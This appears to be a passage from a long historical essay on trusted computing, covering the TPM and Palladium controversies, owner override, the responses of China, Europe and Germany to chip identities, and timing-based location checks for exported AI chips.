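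David Safford of IBM, which was already selling PCs with an early version of the TPM, thought the critics had misunderstood the hardware. In *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA*, Safford (2002) defended the chip but left the defense of Palladium to others. The chip only answered commands, so it could not stop any program from running, and it had no list of approved software. An owner needed a certificate only to prove to someone else that the chip was genuine. IBM's chips did not yet support this, because no customer had asked for it.

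This was a good answer to Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security researcher whose widely read list of questions and answers had described the chip as taking charge when a PC started. In the next version, *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, Anderson (2003) called the chip a "passive monitoring component" and attributed the difference to a design change. But he still wrote that the nexus would check hardware against an approved list, while Biddle had said that Palladium did not require software to be certified.

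Safford's answer does not affect Schoen's argument, because Schoen agreed that the new PCs would run any existing program. A bank does not need to stop Carol from running her browser if it can refuse to deal with anyone who uses that browser. Biddle conceded that a service could say "I will only communicate with this app" and know that it was dealing with the real one. But he said a service could not refuse someone for having another program open, because Palladium would not reveal the full list of open programs.

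### Why a dominant company would use it

Anderson made most of the argument about business incentives. In 2003 a law firm could move from Microsoft Office to the free OpenOffice by installing it, training staff and converting files. Anderson imagined the same firm five years later, with protected documents from perhaps 1,000 clients. It would need each client's permission to open them in another program. Even if 99 per cent agreed, the firm would still need Office for the other ten clients' documents.

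Anderson argued that such costs determine what a software company can charge. If moving to OpenOffice costs a firm £50,000, Microsoft can charge it up to about £50,000 more than the price of OpenOffice before the firm has a reason to leave. If negotiating with clients adds £200,000, the limit rises to £250,000. Anderson thought this explained a remark by Bill Gates that Microsoft had started with music and then found "e-mail and documents" far more interesting.

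Schoen's example was Samba, a free program that lets other computers act as Windows file servers. Its developers had worked out Microsoft's protocol by studying it. If Windows required attestation from every server, Microsoft could block Samba however well it worked. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, made a similar argument about Word files. His *Can You Trust Your Computer?* also describes an employee who receives an illegal order by email and sends it to a reporter, whose computer cannot open it.

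Safford replied that people should blame the application, not the chip. He thought digital rights management (DRM), the use of software to control copying and viewing, was "stupid", but compared banning trusted computing because of it to banning encryption because terrorists use it. The chip was also poorly suited to DRM, which has to resist the PC's owner, because nobody had designed the chip to withstand attacks with laboratory equipment. Anderson expected such attacks to get harder once the chip moved inside the main processor. Safford called that speculation, but manufacturers later built many TPMs into processors and chipsets.

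Microsoft also insisted that Palladium and DRM were separate, though Manferdelli called Palladium "a new and powerful way to enforce the rules that DRM specifies". Microsoft argued in its FAQ that the same tools could protect medical records and let individuals set rules for their own documents. That is true, but it doesn't address the argument about market power, because a patient's rules for medical records don't force anyone to switch word processors.

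Safford was as worried as the critics about Palladium's effect on competition. Microsoft had many patents on the hardware changes and had not promised to license them on reasonable terms, so he thought it "could easily block Linux" from using the changes. Responding to such suspicions, Biddle said Microsoft would aim for as much interoperability as possible, but admitted that people would have to wait to see whether his intentions matched his stated goals.

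### Whether owners could refuse

Microsoft's main reply was that owners would control Palladium. According to its FAQ, nobody would have to switch it on, and the owner would decide which protected programs to run and what to disclose. Biddle invited critics to name one thing a PC could do in 2002 that a Palladium PC would prevent. Safford noted that on IBM's machines the owner could turn the chip off or unplug it.

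The critics replied that owners could turn the feature off, but would then be unable to open protected files or use a bank that required attestation. Anderson thought these losses might be "simply intolerable" by 2008. He compared this to the way many people had to use Word because their friends and colleagues sent them Word documents. Stallman expected many people to switch if only trusted-computing machines could read the latest Word files. He thought people would give in if they each decided alone, so they had to refuse together. In comments on an Intel policy that promised to make the company's own version optional, Schoen (2003) likewise wrote that the technology could reduce owners' choice and control even if they had to opt in.

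Microsoft and its critics were largely talking about different kinds of control. Palladium would have let owners run any program, but it would also have let others refuse to deal with them because of the programs they ran. Owners' freedom in practice would have depended on how many important services required attestation, which nobody could know in 2003.

Anderson and Stallman also feared that companies or governments would remotely delete forbidden documents from people's computers. Microsoft's FAQ said NGSCB had no mechanism for this. Schoen, more accurately than either side, wrote that remote deletion was not part of the design, but that a publisher could build it into a program, and that attestation and sealed storage would then make it very hard for the computer's owner to remove.

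### Schoen's owner override

Schoen wanted to keep attestation but let owners decide what it reported. His proposal, owner override, would let an owner have the chip sign a description of software other than what was running. In the example, Carol could have her PC report 3F9A, receive the contract and open it in her own word processor. A virus could not do this, because the override would require someone to be physically at the PC. A company that owned its employees' PCs would control the override, so employees could not use it to evade company rules.

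An attestation normally shows that nobody has altered the software, but with owner override it shows only that nobody has altered it without the owner's knowledge. Alice's bank could still detect a virus on her PC, the use Microsoft emphasised to the public. Princeton CITP's blog post *Fixing Trusted Computing* argued that the change would remove most of the harm and keep most of the benefit.

Owner override would also defeat every use of attestation that guards against cheating by the computer's owner. Suppose 50 of a game's 1,000 players run altered software. Ordinary attestation lets the game company turn away all 50. With owner override, each of the 50 can report the approved version, so the company receives 1,000 identical reports and can't tell which players altered their software. The same applies to DRM and to projects such as SETI@home, which sent scientific calculations to volunteers'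 PCs and had to guard against false results. Schoen acknowledged these losses and thought them worth accepting.

The legal scholar Stefan Bechtold, writing for Stanford CIS (2003), disagreed with the proposal. He was critical of DRM but did not want to make it impossible, and he objected that owner override would also disable many unrelated services. He also thought laws against bypassing copy protection might forbid owner override in some cases.

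Owner override has another weakness, even when the owner is honest. Suppose a thief's virus controls Alice's PC and passes the bank's challenge to the thief's own PC. The thief lawfully owns that machine, so its chip will sign a report of clean software. The bank can detect this only by recognising Alice's particular TPM, so she would have to give up the anonymity that DAA provides, at least with her bank.

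*Owner Override III* (Bechtold, 2004) describes a compromise proposed by two researchers, Kursawe and Stüble. The owner could send a false report, but the PC would attach the true one, encrypted with the TPM manufacturer's public key. A bank receiving the report could not read the true one, but the manufacturer could, for example in a later dispute over fraud. The owner would have to trust the manufacturer not to reveal it. According to Linux Journal's *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, the companies behind the TPM resisted even Schoen's simpler version.

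### Microsoft's retreat

The criticism played at least some part in Microsoft's decision to drop the name "Palladium". A spokesperson said the new name described the work better, according to IT World Canada's *Microsoft drops 'Palladium' code name*. The company also faced a possible legal dispute with a small firm over the old name. But Microsoft admitted that controversy had tarnished the name, according to Neowin's *What's in a name?*, a repost of a news report. Product manager Mario Juarez said Microsoft had long intended to change it anyway.

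Microsoft first demonstrated NGSCB in May 2003 and gave developers a preview that October. The following May, CRN's *Microsoft Shelves NGSCB Project As NX Moves To Center Stage* (2004) reported that executives had confirmed the end of the project. Microsoft denied this. In Fisher's *Microsoft Modifying Palladium* (2004), Juarez said the company was only "evolving" the project and still planned to include it in the next Windows, then called Longhorn.

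The reports agree that Microsoft was changing course because large customers and software companies did not want to rewrite their programs. Evers (2004) explained in *WinHEC* that the original design protected only small amounts of data, and that developers had to build a separate protected part into each application to use it. Juarez admitted to Fisher that Microsoft had "initially required a lot of application rewrite". He also told CRN that chip security had advanced faster than expected. New AMD and Intel processors could stop programs from running code in parts of memory meant for data, which blocked a common kind of attack with much less work for developers.

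This explanation is convincing because software companies would have had to rewrite their products for customers who did not yet own the new processors, chipsets, graphics cards and keyboards that NGSCB required. Public criticism may have made Microsoft more willing to retreat, but none of the reports gives it as a reason. As with the Pentium III serial number, weak demand is a better explanation than the protests.

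After the 2005 Windows hardware conference, Schoen (2005) reported that Longhorn would not support remote attestation. Microsoft kept only Secure Startup, which one of its managers described to IT World Canada as "the first manifestation of the grand NGSCB plan". Microsoft renamed the feature BitLocker and included it in Longhorn, which it released as Windows Vista.

BitLocker encrypts the drive and can have the TPM seal the key to measurements of the start-up software. If a thief moves the drive to another PC or starts a different operating system, the TPM does not release the key. The owner can still copy files freely, so Schoen did not count BitLocker as DRM. Schneier wrote in *Microsoft's BitLocker* that the feature was Microsoft's first use of the TPM, was off by default and came only with the Ultimate and Enterprise editions of Vista.

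In 2003 Microsoft promised that NGSCB would not force owners to deposit their keys with anyone, though they could choose to. Windows now commonly stores a copy of the BitLocker recovery key in the owner's Microsoft account. In January 2026 the GNU Project complained on its page *Proprietary Insecurity* that Microsoft therefore cannot refuse to give keys to the FBI. The page's claim that Windows reports every key to Microsoft goes too far, because an owner can keep the recovery key elsewhere. But many people never do, so their drives are less private than they probably think.

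Ideas like those in NGSCB returned to Windows years later in forms that needed less new hardware. Microsoft's *Virtualization-based security (VBS) memory enclaves* (2018) describes isolated memory that needs only a processor with ordinary virtual machine support. Microsoft also sells cloud services that rely on attestation, and Russinovich's *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (2026) covers many of them. Owner override would make those attestations worthless to customers, because the cloud company owns the servers and could report whatever it liked.

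### Windows 11 and Google's proposal for websites

Windows 11, released in October 2021, officially requires TPM 2.0. Microsoft ended ordinary support for Windows 10 four years later, so most people who wanted a supported version of Windows needed a PC with the chip. Windows 11 also accepts only fairly recent processors, which ruled out many older PCs whether or not they had the chip.

The requirement weakens the 2003 assurance that trusted hardware would be optional, because buyers of new Windows PCs can hardly avoid that hardware. It also removes a practical obstacle to attestation, since a bank that had demanded attestation in 2008 would have turned away nearly all its customers. The requirement does not give Microsoft a veto over other programs or make owners attest to anyone, but Activision's attestation rule for Call of Duty is already close to what Schoen described.

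In 2023 engineers at Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, which was much closer to Schoen's example of the bank and the browser. A website could ask a visitor's browser for a signed statement about the browser and the device. The browser would get the statement from an attester, such as Google's service on Android phones, and the website would decide whether to trust it. The engineers wanted to help websites detect bots, advertising fraud and cheating in games. Critics, including Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, feared that websites would shut out less common browsers and operating systems.

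The engineers had seen this danger and considered having a small share of browsers withhold the statement at random. If 5 per cent did so, a shop with a million visitors would lose 50,000 genuine customers by turning away everyone without a statement, so it would have good reason to let them in. Like owner override, this would have stopped websites from relying completely on attestation, but the statement would have been withheld at random rather than by the owner's choice. Google abandoned the proposal in November 2023 and said it would work on a narrower one, for media shown inside Android apps.

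### The predictions and the record to 2026

| Prediction | On PCs | On other devices |
|---|---|---|
| Services will accept only approved software (Schoen) | Rare on websites, but some online games do it | Some Android banking apps reject modified systems |
| Free operating systems may not install (Stallman) | Linux still runs on most PCs | Many phones and some PCs with ARM processors block it |
| Clients' locked documents will tie law firms to Office (Anderson) | Did not happen on the scale described | No close equivalent |
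| Music and film protection will rest on the TPM (Anderson) | Companies used other methods | Phones and televisions have their own protected hardware |
| Companies or governments will erase documents remotely (Anderson and Stallman) | Did not happen through trusted computing | Amazon deleted books from Kindle readers in 2009 |

The Kindle case closely resembled the "1984-style retroactive erasure" that Stallman warned about. After finding that a seller had no right to offer certain e-books, including George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Amazon deleted them from customers' devices and refunded the price. Amazon did not need attestation for this, because it already controlled the software on the Kindle.

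On PCs the critics were wrong about the timing, and Stallman said so. In a 2015 note he called the TPM "a total failure" as a basis for copy protection and said it was not dangerous. Free systems had adopted the chip, and LWN's *OLS* (2005) reported that the Linux kernel already supported it. In 2022 Stallman reversed this view because TPM 2.0 supported remote attestation in practice, and he called the threat "terrifyingly real". The Call of Duty rule gives his warning some support, but losing access to parts of a game is a much smaller harm than losing a bank account or a client's files.

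The critics' argument applies much better to phones. The company that makes a phone usually controls its hardware and start-up software, so it can build in attestation without persuading owners to buy new parts. Google's Play Integrity service lets an app check whether the phone runs an approved version of Android. Stallman noted that some banking apps therefore do not work on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android.

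Anderson predicted in 2003 that people would remain free to change open-source software, but that protected services would not accept the changed version. GrapheneOS users are in that position. Banks have a reason for the check, since malware on a modified phone could steal a customer's money. But GrapheneOS exists largely to make Android more secure, and a bank that accepts only Google-approved systems turns away GrapheneOS users along with people whose phones are unsafe.

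## How China, Europe and other governments answered American chip identities

Most of the companies behind these chips were American, so American agencies could pressure them, openly or in secret. This worried foreign governments that bought computers, but not American home users. A ministry in Beijing or Berlin could not rule out such pressure by inspecting the hardware.

From 1999, foreign governments asked questions, told manufacturers to switch features off, kept machines off the internet, set conditions for their own purchases, backed domestic substitutes and tried to change the international standard. China did almost all of this, but its drive to replace foreign technology had much wider causes than chip identities. European officials did not go as far, and most of their objections were about the identities and who controlled them.

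### What the European Parliament's study recommended

Accounts of the Pentium III dispute often say that the European Parliament moved to ban the chip. It did not. The claim goes back to a study that Franck Leprévost of the Technical University of Berlin wrote for Parliament's technology assessment programme, STOA, in April 1999. The study carried a notice that it did not necessarily represent Parliament's views. Leprévost (1999), in *Encryption and cryptosystems in electronic surveillance*, recommended that the relevant committees take three steps:

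1. They should ask American agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), what part they had played in creating the serial number.
2. At the same time, they should commission independent experts to assess the risks, including surveillance and forged numbers.
3. Depending on the results, and only "if appropriate", they should consider legal measures to keep chips with such numbers out of European computers.

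Later accounts tend to quote the third step without its condition. The Dutch magazine Computable was more accurate. It reported the call for an expert assessment and for questions to the NSA and FBI, but did not report a ban.

Most of the study concerned other kinds of surveillance. Leprévost believed that Microsoft, Netscape and Lotus had set up their email encryption so that the NSA could read messages sent outside the United States. That explains the question to the agencies, but the study gave no evidence that either agency was involved with Intel's number. It also left open whether a serial number could be copied, although Schneier had already explained in January that untrusted software could report any number.

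Leprévost feared that Europe had only a few months to act before Intel's market share of over 80 per cent made the serial number a de facto standard. Parliament appears to have taken none of the three steps. Later that year Becker, a visiting researcher at STOA, wrote an overview of this study and three others on surveillance, *Development of Surveillance Technology and Risk of Abuse of Economic Information* (Becker, 1999). It summarised Leprévost's work on encryption but did not mention the serial number. By April 2000 Intel was dropping the number anyway. That July Parliament returned to the wider subject of surveillance and set up a temporary committee on Echelon, the surveillance network run by the United States and its allies.

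### China's 1999 notice

China's government went straight to instructions. On 25 August 1999 the Chinese army's newspaper, PLA Daily, described a notice from the Ministry of Information Industry. According to Cao (1999), in *The Wolf Has Come*, the rules were as follows:

- Chinese computer manufacturers had to disable the serial number.
- All Pentium III products in China had to undergo inspection.
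- Government agencies, and critical sectors such as banks, telecommunications and the military, had to disable the number when they bought a Pentium III computer.
- Even with the number disabled, they could use the computer only on its own or on an internal network.

The first rule required what IBM, Dell and other American manufacturers had promised in February. The last was much stricter and more effective, because Zero-Knowledge Systems had already got round Intel's switch, whereas a computer with no route to the internet can't send its number to a foreign website.

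But Cao added that linking any government office network to the internet was strictly forbidden. Officials who obeyed that rule had to keep their computers offline regardless of the processor, so the serial number may have changed less in Chinese government offices than the headlines suggested.

Intel spokesman Howard High told Tech Monitor that, as far as he was aware, Intel could still sell Pentium III systems to the Chinese government if the number was disabled. This was consistent with the notice, and Intel could easily accept the condition because hardly anyone was using the number. His reply did not address the ban on internet connections, but that ban did not stop agencies from buying the chip.

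Cao discussed the Pentium III in only two paragraphs of a long article, and in the first also complained that Windows 98 sent users' information to Microsoft without telling them. Cao mainly argued that China relied too heavily on foreign technology and needed its own operating system. Cao also claimed that the United States had disabled Iraqi computers in the Gulf War with an "information bomb".

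China also had more immediate reasons to worry. In April 1999 the CIH virus had damaged 360,000 computers there, according to official figures in a June report, U.S. Embassy Beijing's *China* (1999). In the same report, diplomats described a conversation with Wu Shizhong, who ran China's centre for certifying security products. Wu suggested that American companies could meet Chinese needs by replacing the encryption module in their software with a Chinese-made one. He was proposing to replace the sensitive part of an American product two months before Cao's article, but his concern was encryption, and the embassy's report does not mention the serial number.

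### Europe's data protection authorities and the TPM

The TPM was another chip identity for European officials to consider, and this time they could comment before most people had one. The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of the European Union's data protection authorities, met several times with the Trusted Computing Group in 2003. It published its conclusions the following January in its *Working Document on Trusted Computing Platforms* (2004).

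The authorities thought engineers had learned from the Pentium III. They were pleased that the group had adopted several of their suggestions in version 1.2 of the TPM specification, and they considered direct anonymous attestation (DAA) an improvement. But they noticed that each application would choose between DAA and a Privacy CA, so users could not be sure of getting the more private method.

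The authorities also used a stricter definition of anonymity than the cryptographers did. If a bookshop used Alice's DAA pseudonym to profile her over five years, they would no longer call her anonymous. They wanted random identifiers to be the first choice, with lasting ones used only where a service needed them and for as short a time as possible.

The Article 29 Working Party disagreed with some companies in the group that said individuals were free to choose whether to use a TPM. An employer owns the TPMs at work and decides which functions an employee can control. People could still refuse to use one at home in 2004, but the Working Party expected the TPM to become "a necessary feature to participate in the information society". That prediction looks accurate now that Windows 11 requires a TPM.

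The working party was only advisory and could not force anyone to use DAA. But it pointed out that a Privacy CA established in Europe would have to obey European data protection law, so the records that worried Camenisch would have some legal protection.

### Conditions in New Zealand and Germany

New Zealand's government was most concerned about its own documents. It warned agencies not to switch on a feature in Microsoft Office 2003 that restricted what people could do with a file. Computerworld New Zealand reported that officials feared the feature would interfere with laws on freedom of information, archives and privacy. Then, in September 2006, the State Services Commission, which oversaw the civil service, issued *Trusted Computing and Digital Rights Management Principles & Policies*, which contained four principles and 13 policies.

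Suppose a consultant sends a ministry a report that only one approved program can open, and a year later adds an expiry date. Once the report expires, the ministry can't show an auditor the evidence for its decision. The policies required an official to know about and agree to any such restriction before relying on the report. The consultant could not change the restriction later without the ministry's consent, and the restriction could not stop auditors from doing their work.

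The commission also set three conditions for remote attestation and other background messages. An agency could use a trusted computing product only if:

- the supplier documented what triggered each message and what the message contained;
- the product sent no other messages;
- the agency could refuse any message that the government found unacceptable.

The policies recommended that a government-recognised authority check the product against the documentation. This was much more precise than asking for an off switch. A ministry might be willing to attest to its own network but not to a foreign film company.

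The policies applied to New Zealand's agencies, not to manufacturers, and a small country could not expect Microsoft or Intel to redesign a product for it. The commission added detailed standards in July 2007. It later handed responsibility for them to the national archives, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *Archives NZ takes on government rights management role*. This made sense because the rules were mainly about keeping documents readable.

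Germany's government wanted to change the devices themselves. It published a position paper on trusted computing in 2004, key requirements in 2007 and a more explicit set in 2012. In the 2012 paper, it said that owners must have complete control of the trusted computing systems in their devices, and could give that control to someone else only by "conscious and informed consent" (quoted by FSFE, a European free software group, 2012). It also said that manufacturers should deliver devices with these systems switched off, and that owners should be able to switch them off again later (quoted in *German government issues white paper on secure boot*, mkerrisk, 2012).

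This came close to what Intel's critics had wanted in 1999, but the government had no law to enforce it. The government "emphatically" urged manufacturers to offer such devices to private buyers too. The following July, FSFE's German coordinator wrote to the consumer protection minister that the group had seen no response from manufacturers (Kirschner 2013). Kirschner had welcomed the paper, so he had no reason to play down its success.

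A month later the newspaper Zeit reported on internal documents from Germany's economics ministry. The documents described the new form of trusted computing as unacceptable for the federal administration and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Redmondmag's *German Agency Sees Security Issues with Windows 8 and TPM 2.0* (2013). The BSI, the federal agency for information security, then confirmed that it saw problems with using Windows 8 with TPM 2.0. Saarinen's *Germany warns against Windows 8 security* (2013) described the agency's concern as being that users would lose control.

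### China builds its own module

China treated the TPM mainly as an encryption product. In April 2006, officials spread the news that Hewlett-Packard and Dell were selling PCs in China with foreign-made TPMs, probably in breach of the rules of the state office for commercial encryption. *Industriepolitische Auswirkungen von sicheren IT-Plattformen auf Basis der „Trusted Computing“ (TC) Technologie* (Büllingen, Stamm and colleagues, 2008), a study for Germany's economics ministry, described what happened next.

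The two companies replied that their TPMs only identified users and could not encrypt anything. Identification had been the whole objection to Intel's number in 1999, but seven years later American companies presented it as harmless. The encryption office rejected their argument and ruled that a TPM was a commercial encryption tool. Chinese users were not allowed to use foreign encryption tools, and Hewlett-Packard and Dell stopped selling the machines.

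Sony and the Taiwanese company ASUS began to offer PCs with TPMs made by the Chinese company Sinosun. Hoping to protect their own sales, Intel and Microsoft helped Sinosun and the Chinese PC maker Lenovo test their TPMs for compatibility. Sinosun's chips soon appeared on most motherboards for the Chinese market.

This changed who made the chip and who could vouch for its key, but Chinese users were no harder to identify, because a TPM from Sinosun still gave each computer its own key. The dispute was about which country controlled the technology. Büllingen and colleagues searched Chinese online media, forums and blogs and found almost no discussion of how TPMs might affect privacy or users' rights.

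In December 2007 China published specifications for its equivalent of the TPM, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), which uses Chinese encryption algorithms. In a leaked cable, U.S. Embassy Beijing (2008) called it the Trusted Computing Module and saw it as part of an effort to promote domestic standards and reduce reliance on foreign technology.

Chinese companies disagreed about how far their technology should diverge from the rest of the world's. Lenovo, which wanted to sell abroad, favoured compatibility with foreign products. Jetway, which had roots at Wuhan University, wanted to redevelop everything from the hardware to the applications, and made TPMs that did not follow the international standard. The army was interested, but Büllingen and colleagues knew of no company that used Jetway's chips. Great Wall, which was state-owned, took a middle course. By 2007 it had supplied more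 than 50,000 trusted PCs to the government and army, and every component of its newest model except the processor was Chinese.

The Chinese government eventually pursued both aims. It developed incompatible standards for use at home, while Chinese companies worked within the Trusted Computing Group to stay competitive abroad.

Russia also treats TPMs as encryption products. Importers into Russia and its customs partners need either a licence or a notification registered with the FSB, the Russian security service. Some PC makers have avoided this requirement by selling models there without a working TPM.

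### National algorithms and the vote on TPM 2.0

The Trusted Computing Group (2009) announced in August 2009 that version 1.2 of the TPM specification had become an international standard, ISO/IEC 11889. The standard left little room for a country that wanted to use its own cryptography. A TPM 1.2 used RSA for its keys and SHA-1 for its hashes, and each register that stored software measurements had exactly enough space for one 160-bit SHA-1 hash. A chip that replaced these algorithms with Chinese ones did not meet the TPM 1.2 specification.

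TPM 2.0 gives each algorithm a number instead. A key or a hash carries the number of its algorithm, and commands such as the one for signing work with whichever algorithm the number names. The list includes three Chinese algorithms, SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashes and SM4 for encryption. A Chinese ministry could use them to check a PC as follows:

1. The PC's TPM has a set of measurement registers for SM3, either beside the usual set or instead of it.
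2. When the PC starts, it measures each program with SM3 and stores the results there.
3. The TPM signs the results with an SM2 key.
4. The ministry's server checks the signature and compares the results with its own list of approved SM3 values.

A server abroad that supports only RSA and the American SHA-256 hash could not check this report, even though the TPM follows the international standard. Using Chinese algorithms also would not show the ministry whether a foreign manufacturer had hidden anything else in the chip, so China still had a reason to want Chinese manufacturers.

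Germany objected to this flexibility, though not because of China's algorithms. In October 2014 its national standards body, DIN (2014), asked for the withdrawal of the TPM 2.0 draft. The draft allowed so many variants that a buyer could no longer tell from the standard what a TPM would do. Manufacturers could leave out any command that the text did not make mandatory, and even RSA was optional. DIN compared the draft with the government's demands:

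| What Germany wanted | What DIN found in the draft |
|---|---|
| The TPM is off until the owner makes an informed decision to switch it on | The TPM is on when the buyer receives the device |
| The owner chooses which functions to use | The owner cannot switch the TPM off completely |
| The owner alone controls the TPM | Firmware or the operating system can overrule the owner |
| The design protects privacy | DAA is only an optional feature |

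The third dispute was the most serious. TPM 2.0 divides its keys into several groups, each with its own password or policy. The PC's firmware usually controls one of these groups, so the company that writes the firmware has powers the owner lacks. DIN warned that German government computers might end up "under alien control". It also doubted that such machines could satisfy the right to the confidentiality and integrity of computer systems that Germany's constitutional court had recognised in 2008.

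The Trusted Computing Group had explained that the new design made it easier for companies to manage their PCs remotely. DIN found this implausible, because those companies already own the PCs and could have managed them under the old rules. DIN makes a good point about ownership but underestimates the practical problem, since a company with 20,000 laptops does not want someone to visit each one and switch on its TPM.

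As a compromise, DIN proposed that the standard include profiles for particular kinds of device. At least one would guarantee owners of ordinary computers as much control as they had with TPM 1.2. Each manufacturer could then have followed the profile that suited its product, and buyers would have known what they were getting.

The draft became a standard in 2015. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library Specification Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2015) lists 23 countries that voted for it, including China, Russia, France and the United States. Germany is not on the list, which does not show whether Germany voted against the standard or abstained.

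The voting record does not include reasons. China's yes vote is most easily explained by the standard's new room for Chinese algorithms and by the hopes of companies like Lenovo to sell abroad. The vote did not commit China to using foreign TPMs. The 2009 edition remained available through 2025, according to ISO/IEC (2009), which was at most a small consolation for Germany. A new revision of the standard began in May 2026, and DIN's *Informationstechnik* (2026) lists a September draft meant to replace the 2015 text.

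### China's list of approved processors

Great Wall's PC of 2007 still depended on a foreign processor. On 26 December 2023 China's finance and industry ministries published purchasing guidelines aimed at that dependence, which told government departments to buy only computers and servers with "safe and reliable" processors. On the same day a state testing agency published a list of approved processors, all of them Chinese, from companies such as Phytium and Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. Lim (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported in *Beijing reportedly doesn’t want Intel, AMD or Microsoft on its government computers* that the guidelines also told departments to move from Windows to Chinese operating systems.

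Under the 2023 guidelines, a foreign company could apply for approval, but it would have to hand over its complete research and development documents and its code. Intel and AMD would be very unlikely to agree, since a Chinese competitor could make great use of that material. By contrast, the 1999 notice let Intel keep its Chinese government customers by changing one setting.

In October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry body, called for a security review of Intel's products. It said the products had frequent vulnerabilities and alleged that Intel's chips contained a backdoor, a hidden or reserved means of access that the owner does not control. In July 2025 a Chinese standards committee began to revise the country's trusted computing standard for servers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Standardisation Administration issued plan for the revision of recommended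 national standard* (2025). That summer Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about its AI chips.

### What would have happened without the serial number or the TPM

China would almost certainly have tried to replace foreign processors even if Intel had never put a serial number in its chips. Its government applied similar policies to products that had nothing to do with chip identities. In 1999 it restricted the production, sale and use of encryption products. In 2003 it tried to make a Chinese encryption standard, WAPI, compulsory for wireless networks, but dropped the requirement after strong foreign resistance. It then proposed WAPI as an international standard and lost by 17 votes to eight, IT World Canada reported, but said it would keep supporting WAPI at home.

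By 2008 China was planning compulsory certification for 13 categories of security product, including firewalls, backup software and spam filters. The U.S. Embassy in Beijing reported in a cable that year that Chinese officials would examine the source code of some of them. Since the plan covered products without chip serial numbers, such as spam filters, the common issue in these measures was foreign control of security technology.

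China's approved list of 2023 excludes AMD as well as Intel, although AMD's K6-III, which campaigners recommended in 1999, had no serial number. Lim attributes the policy to worries that foreign technology gives Washington leverage. Chinese officials sped up their plans in 2021, after American sanctions damaged Huawei. Being unable to buy chips threatens a government much more than a serial number it can switch off.

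Chinese pressure continued after Intel withdrew the serial number, which suggests that the number was not China's main concern. China introduced the WAPI rules three years after the Pentium 4 went on sale without the number, and acted against foreign TPMs in 2006. The number itself probably led only to the order to disable it and the inspections, and gave a useful example to people like Cao, who already wanted a Chinese operating system.

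The identities mattered more in Europe. Parliament lost interest in the Pentium III, and none of the action Leprévost had proposed followed. Data protection authorities returned to the subject when the TPM introduced a new identity, and the Trusted Computing Group adopted some of their suggestions in its design.

Protectionism also poorly explains Germany's objections to TPM 2.0. Infineon, a German company, was one of the first three to sell TPMs and stood to gain from a standard that put one in every PC. Even so, the German government asked for owner control in 2012, and DIN defended the same demand two years later.

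## What identity and location checks on AI chips now require

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers still get some into the country. A chip identity alone does little to stop this, because an official can use a serial number or an endorsement key to identify the chip that is responding, but not to find out which country it is in.

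By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law requiring location verification for AI chips, but it was considering one, the Chip Security Act, as part of the annual defence bill. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, had just announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies that rent out AI chips and are not among the large general cloud providers.

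### The identifiers already in server chips

Intel brought back a readable serial number in 2013, but only in its Xeon processors for servers. Ordinary programs can't read the number, called the Protected Processor Inventory Number (PPIN), because only the operating system and its drivers can reach the register that holds it. Under Intel's programming manual, server makers should let owners opt in through the BIOS. An inventory program can block further reading once it has read the number. Linux shows the PPIN only to an administrator and adds it to records of hardware errors, so that staff in a large data centre can find the faulty processor. AMD's server processors have a similar number.

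The PPIN did not provoke a campaign like the one in 1999. Intel had adopted the default that Gladman asked for then, and most of the buyers were companies that wanted the number for asset management.

Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, which lists everything its Fleet Intelligence software collects, describes two readable GPU identifiers: a UUID, which is a code unique to each GPU, and a serial number for warranty claims and inventories. Software on the server reads both, so a dishonest operator could report false ones, much as a Pentium III owner could. Identifiers can also be misreported by mistake. According to its release notes, Fleet Intelligence reported duplicate serial numbers for one model, the GB200, until Nvidia fixed the fault.

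Newer Nvidia GPUs can also sign messages. When Nvidia released Fleet Intelligence for general use in May 2026, it said that the GPU's measurements carry a digital signature, backed by certificates on the device that trace back to Nvidia.

### How timing limits a chip's distance

A location check can combine the signing key with a time measurement. Suppose a neocloud in Kuala Lumpur owns a GPU, and the checker runs a landmark (a server at a known location) in Singapore, about 310 km away. The landmark sends the GPU a nonce and times the signed reply. The signature and the manufacturer's certificate show which GPU answered. The checker then converts the time into a maximum distance and compares it with a record of where that GPU should be.

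Software on the server can also report the GPU's serial number, firmware version and workload. These reports help with maintenance, but the operator controls the software, so the checker can't treat them as proof of location.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 800 km there and back, so the GPU is within 400 km of Singapore. That rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Radio and laser links through the air are about 50 per cent faster than fibre, so a very cautious checker would use a limit of 600 km, which still rules out Shenzhen.

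A slow reply proves much less, because the delay may come from indirect cables, a busy network or the time the GPU needs to sign. If signing takes 10 milliseconds, the GPU in Kuala Lumpur takes at least about 13 milliseconds to answer, and the checker can conclude only that it is within 1,300 km. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the limit is 3,000 km, which includes Shenzhen, but the GPU may still be in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. The checker could subtract a typical signing time, but would then underestimate the distance of any GPU that signed faster than expected.

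The check is also better at telling distant countries apart than neighbouring ones. A circle of 400 km around Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China. Adding landmarks narrows the area, because the GPU has to be inside every circle, but they can't show whether it is in the right building.

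Timing locates the signing key, so a reply would no longer show where the chip was if someone had extracted the key.

### What CSET concluded

The most detailed recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. *Tracking AI Chips* compared methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they were. CSET preferred a central system of timed pings, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It considered pings more robust than other electronic ways of locating a chip, and more robust than inventory software, video inspections or having owners mail chips in. Pings would also cost less than physical inspections and scale better as the number of chips grew.

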